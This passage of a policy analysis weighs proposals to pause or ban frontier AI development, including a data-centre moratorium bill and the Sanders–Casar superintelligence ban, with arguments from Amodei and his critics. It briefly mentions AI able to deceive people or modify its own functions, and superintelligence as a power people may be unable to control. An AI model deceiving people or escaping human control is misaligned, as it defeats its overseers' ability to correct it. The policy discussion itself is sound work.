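In the first row, developers would have reached the same level by the same date without a pause. But they would have built several models along the way, and people could have learned from each one's failures before the next arrived. A pause that leads to a single 144-fold jump could be more dangerous than no pause. The real jump would probably be smaller, because investors would buy fewer chips for companies that couldn't train with them and researchers test some ideas only in large training runs.

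Lawmakers can reduce the jump by pausing construction as well. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026 aims to impose "a moratorium on the construction of new data centers" (U.S. Senate, 2026). A draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders covers AI data centres above 20 megawatts that have either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single server rack, and would also stop upgrades. Inspectors could check all of this without examining what the chips compute. Twenty megawatts can power about 28,000 H100s, not counting cooling, and these could perform 10^25 FLOP in about ten days. The bill would therefore slow the growth of computing power, but existing data centres could still train very large models.

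That moratorium would end once Congress had passed one or more laws requiring, among other things, federal approval of AI products before release. This condition is easy to verify because Congress can check which laws it has passed. But the condition adds little to Congress's powers, since the same majority could repeal the moratorium.

A government could also end a training pause in steps. If it let effective compute triple every six months, developers would need five steps to close a 144-fold gap, and each new model could give some warning before the next. Officials would have to track algorithmic efficiency, as they would to keep a compute cap up to date.

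### The case against stopping, and for a ban

A pause is in effect a ban if nobody can meet the condition for ending it. Scher and colleagues' treaty, for example, would last until AI development can proceed without the risks of superintelligence, and nobody knows how to show that it can. Critics may reasonably object that voters who support a pause haven't agreed to a ban, though some supporters openly want one.

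Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. The last point depends on his view that the danger varies with how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can inspect the model's workings, and whether it holds the model back when something looks wrong. He adds that well-built AI would be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. He would slow development instead, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

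That last promise leaves the decision to a company with a lot of money at stake. Common Dreams (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but criticizes Anthropic's lobbying. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. This criticism bears more on Anthropic's reliability than on the merits of Amodei's argument. Amodei's point about authoritarian states is stronger against a national pause than against a verified international one.

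Advocates of a ban think nobody should build a system that people may be unable to control, however careful the developer. A British legislator quoted by Pinsent Masons said superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". Some AI company employees agree. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the most likely result of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Scholz supports a ban for the foreseeable future, which leaves room for lifting it later.

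Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, make a narrower argument against Amodei's plan. According to Common Dreams, they say that regulating models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They expect companies would carry on as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". This is the dependence claim, but they use it to argue for stopping development instead of postponing regulation. If they are right, it also counts against any pause that ends by handing decisions to an agency.

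### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would combine a permanent ban with a temporary pause. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the pause based on the bill's section-by-section summary. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, which is the same threshold as the AI Act's and a tenth of Illinois's. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

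The ban relies on a description of the AI it covers, whereas the pause relies on a number. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a "broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead describes AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Prosecutors could argue that some current models already meet the first definition, but the second would be much harder to satisfy. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help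 design weapons of mass destruction. Officials would need evaluations to enforce that part. The wording matters to defendants because violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

Checking whether a department has its staff and rules doesn't require evaluating a model, so the dependence claim doesn't apply to the condition for ending the pause. But the condition is vague. Federal agencies nearly always have vacancies, so a department might never be "fully staffed" in the literal sense. A president who disliked the pause could instead appoint people who would quickly issue weak rules.

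The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shows how opponents can keep an agency from working. Congress created the bureau in 2010, but senators who wanted to weaken it blocked the confirmation of a director until 2013. Without a director, it could not use some of its powers over lenders that were not banks. The Sanders–Casar bill would give AI companies the opposite incentive, because they couldn't train their largest models until the department was running. They would lobby to have it staffed quickly and with people they liked.

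After the pause, the department would still have to decide which systems to approve. Roll Call reports that companies would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. The department could also order a company to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or make it inoperative, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide, 2026). The department could check a plan's security arrangements and the size of its training run without evaluating a model, but it would need to evaluate models for final approval unless it approved or refused all of them.

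An institutional exit therefore transfers the dependence to the agency, as the gain-of-function pause transferred it to a review panel. Officials would still gain staff, legal powers and a veto over the developer, none of which they have now. As with drugs, the prospect of a refusal would also give companies a reason to develop better tests. Much would then depend on how the agency treated a model that it couldn't show to be either safe or unsafe. If it refused approval, the pause would in effect continue for that model. If it gave in to pressure from companies that had waited months, it would be issuing the stamp of approval that Westover and Sheffield describe.

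*Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that both versions of the bill, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, were still in committee after Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. They expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, one of the nonprofits suing to freeze frontier development, said that a "more measured approach" was necessary, though it praised the sponsors.
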